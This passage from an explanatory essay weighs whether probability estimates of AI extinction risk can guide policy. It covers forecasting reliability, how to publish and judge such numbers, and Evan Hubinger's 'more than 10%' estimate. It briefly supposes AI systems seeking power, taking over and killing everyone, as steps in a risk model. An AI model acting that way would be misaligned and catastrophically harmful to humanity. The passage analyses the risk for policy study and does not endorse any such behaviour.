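All of this assumes that the starting estimate is meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such estimates, because they have neither a good reference class nor a tested theory behind them. Some models estimate how much computation a brain-like AI would need, but not how likely people are to lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that figure would cover only present technology.

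So a forecaster can only ask people to trust her judgement. Shendruk calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining many baseless numbers produces another baseless number. She also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as fraud and sexual blackmail with faked images.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates for rare disasters are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never says less than 1%. On an ordinary mix of questions, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better, even with a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A forecaster could therefore overestimate the probability of rare disasters a thousandfold without anyone noticing.

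A test using only rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and her estimates are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so if none did, that would be evidence that her estimates were too high. But the test would measure her skill at forecasting those events, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to AI.

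The lack of evidence matters more when a government wants to restrict what people do. If it bans companies from releasing models that anyone can download, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes them a reason they can examine. They also warn about multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people is 82 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any policy. A one-in-a-million chance is 8,200 expected deaths. The policy then depends on a difference between probabilities that forecasters have little means of checking.

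One reply is that words are no more reliable than numbers and hide disagreement better. Two advisers can both call the risk "significant" when one means 1% and the other means 30%. Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities also let people check who has predicted AI progress well. Hickman works for the forecasting website Metaculus, so she has a stake in this argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. But if she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have learned her estimate.

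Another reply is that decisions imply probabilities. If a pause is justified only when the risk exceeds 8%, a government that rejects it for that reason is acting as if the risk were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain. This reply shows that nobody can avoid making a judgement, but not that anyone's judgement is accurate enough to justify a costly law.

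Many decisions don't require a very accurate estimate. Suppose mandatory incident reports are justified if the risk is above 0.01%, emergency plans for shutting down data centres if it is above 0.1%, and a halt to development if it is above 8%. Someone who says 0.4% and someone who says 6% should both support the reports and the plans and oppose the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, including negligible ones. However, someone who says 20% should support the halt, so people with different estimates may still disagree about the most drastic measures.

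The objection is therefore strongest when someone offers a bare number as a reason for a drastic policy. It is weaker when people use probabilities to organise an argument, compare assumptions or choose what to study, because they can do so without claiming to know whether the risk is 4% or 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their evidence and how they reached their numbers, not to stop forecasting.

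### What to publish with the number

The next table shows what such an explanation could contain, using the illustrative model that gave 5.9%.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | No human being is alive, and someone would have been if not for what AI did or helped people do |
| Deadline | End of 2050, judged on the evidence available in October 2026 |
| Assumptions | People take the precautions they are likely to take; dangerous AI may never arrive |
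| Structure | Arrival, takeoff speed, response, power-seeking, success and extinction, plus misuse as a separate route |
| Main inputs | Arrival 80%; fast takeoff 40%; adequate response 20% if fast and 50% if slow; extinction after takeover 50%; misuse 0.5% |
| Result and range | About 6%; between 0.6% and 13% if takeoff speed and the deadliness of a takeover both vary |
| Most sensitive part | Whether a takeover kills everyone by 2050; plausible answers move the total from 0.8% to 8.4% |
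| What would change it | If AI systems run a power station without human workers by 2035, about 11%; if not, about 3.5% |

The last row assumes, as in the earlier example, that the sign has a 60% chance of appearing if extinction is coming and a 30% chance otherwise. She should also publish the power-seeking and success figures for each case, so that readers can repeat the calculation. They can then keep her structure and replace the numbers they disagree with, which is much easier than building a model from nothing. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends this approach.

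She should write "about 6%" instead of 5.9%, because the decimal place suggests a precision that none of the inputs has. She should also explain that the range shows how far the result moves when two inputs change. It isn't a range that contains the true risk 90% of the time, and it doesn't cover mistakes in the estimate's structure.

Even a range may not show how much evidence there is. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides, one might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and as many as four could have one. Similarly, someone could arrive at a 25% risk of catastrophe from strong evidence or from almost none, if a quarter of it points to catastrophe and the rest points against. Someone with almost no evidence should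 expect new evidence to change her estimate much more.

Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. These questions are useful, but his methods for combining the answers need more caution. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined certainty is 32% if the rest of each answer reflects ignorance, but one of his methods gives 4.2% if the rest is evidence against catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of method can produce strange results.

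### Judging someone else's number

Few personal estimates come with this much explanation. Shendruk's table of well-known people's estimates gives Dario Amodei 10–25% and Elon Musk 10–30%, with no deadline for either. A reader can still ask a few questions about such a number, and the table below applies them to Evan Hubinger's September estimate.

| Question | Hubinger's "more than 10%" |
|---|---|
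| Is the event clear? | Yes. He wrote about AI killing all humans, not about losing control. |
| Is there a deadline? | Yes, ten years, although some retellings changed it. |
| Is it a forecast or a warning? | It reads as a forecast, but his quoted statements don't say what response he expects from governments. |
| Can readers see the parts? | Partly. He named superintelligence from recursive self-improvement and the lack of an alignment plan, but gave no probabilities for the steps. |
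| Is there a range? | Only a lower limit. Both 11% and 90% would fit. |
| What is the evidence, and does he have an interest? | He leads alignment work at Anthropic and knows its methods well. The company may gain from making AI sound powerful, but hardly from admitting that it has no plan. |
| What would change it? | His quoted statements name no event that would raise or lower it. |

His estimate defines the event and the deadline more clearly than most, so others can compare it with their own. It is good evidence that someone who knows the technical problems well is seriously worried, but much weaker evidence that the risk is above 10% rather than, say, 3%, because readers can't check how he arrived at the number.

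The most useful question to ask him is how likely superintelligence is to arrive within the ten years. If he gives it a 50% chance and all of the risk comes from it, his figure implies that, if superintelligence does arrive in that time, there is at least a 20% chance (0.1 / 0.5) that it kills everyone by the deadline. Readers could then dispute the timing and the danger separately.
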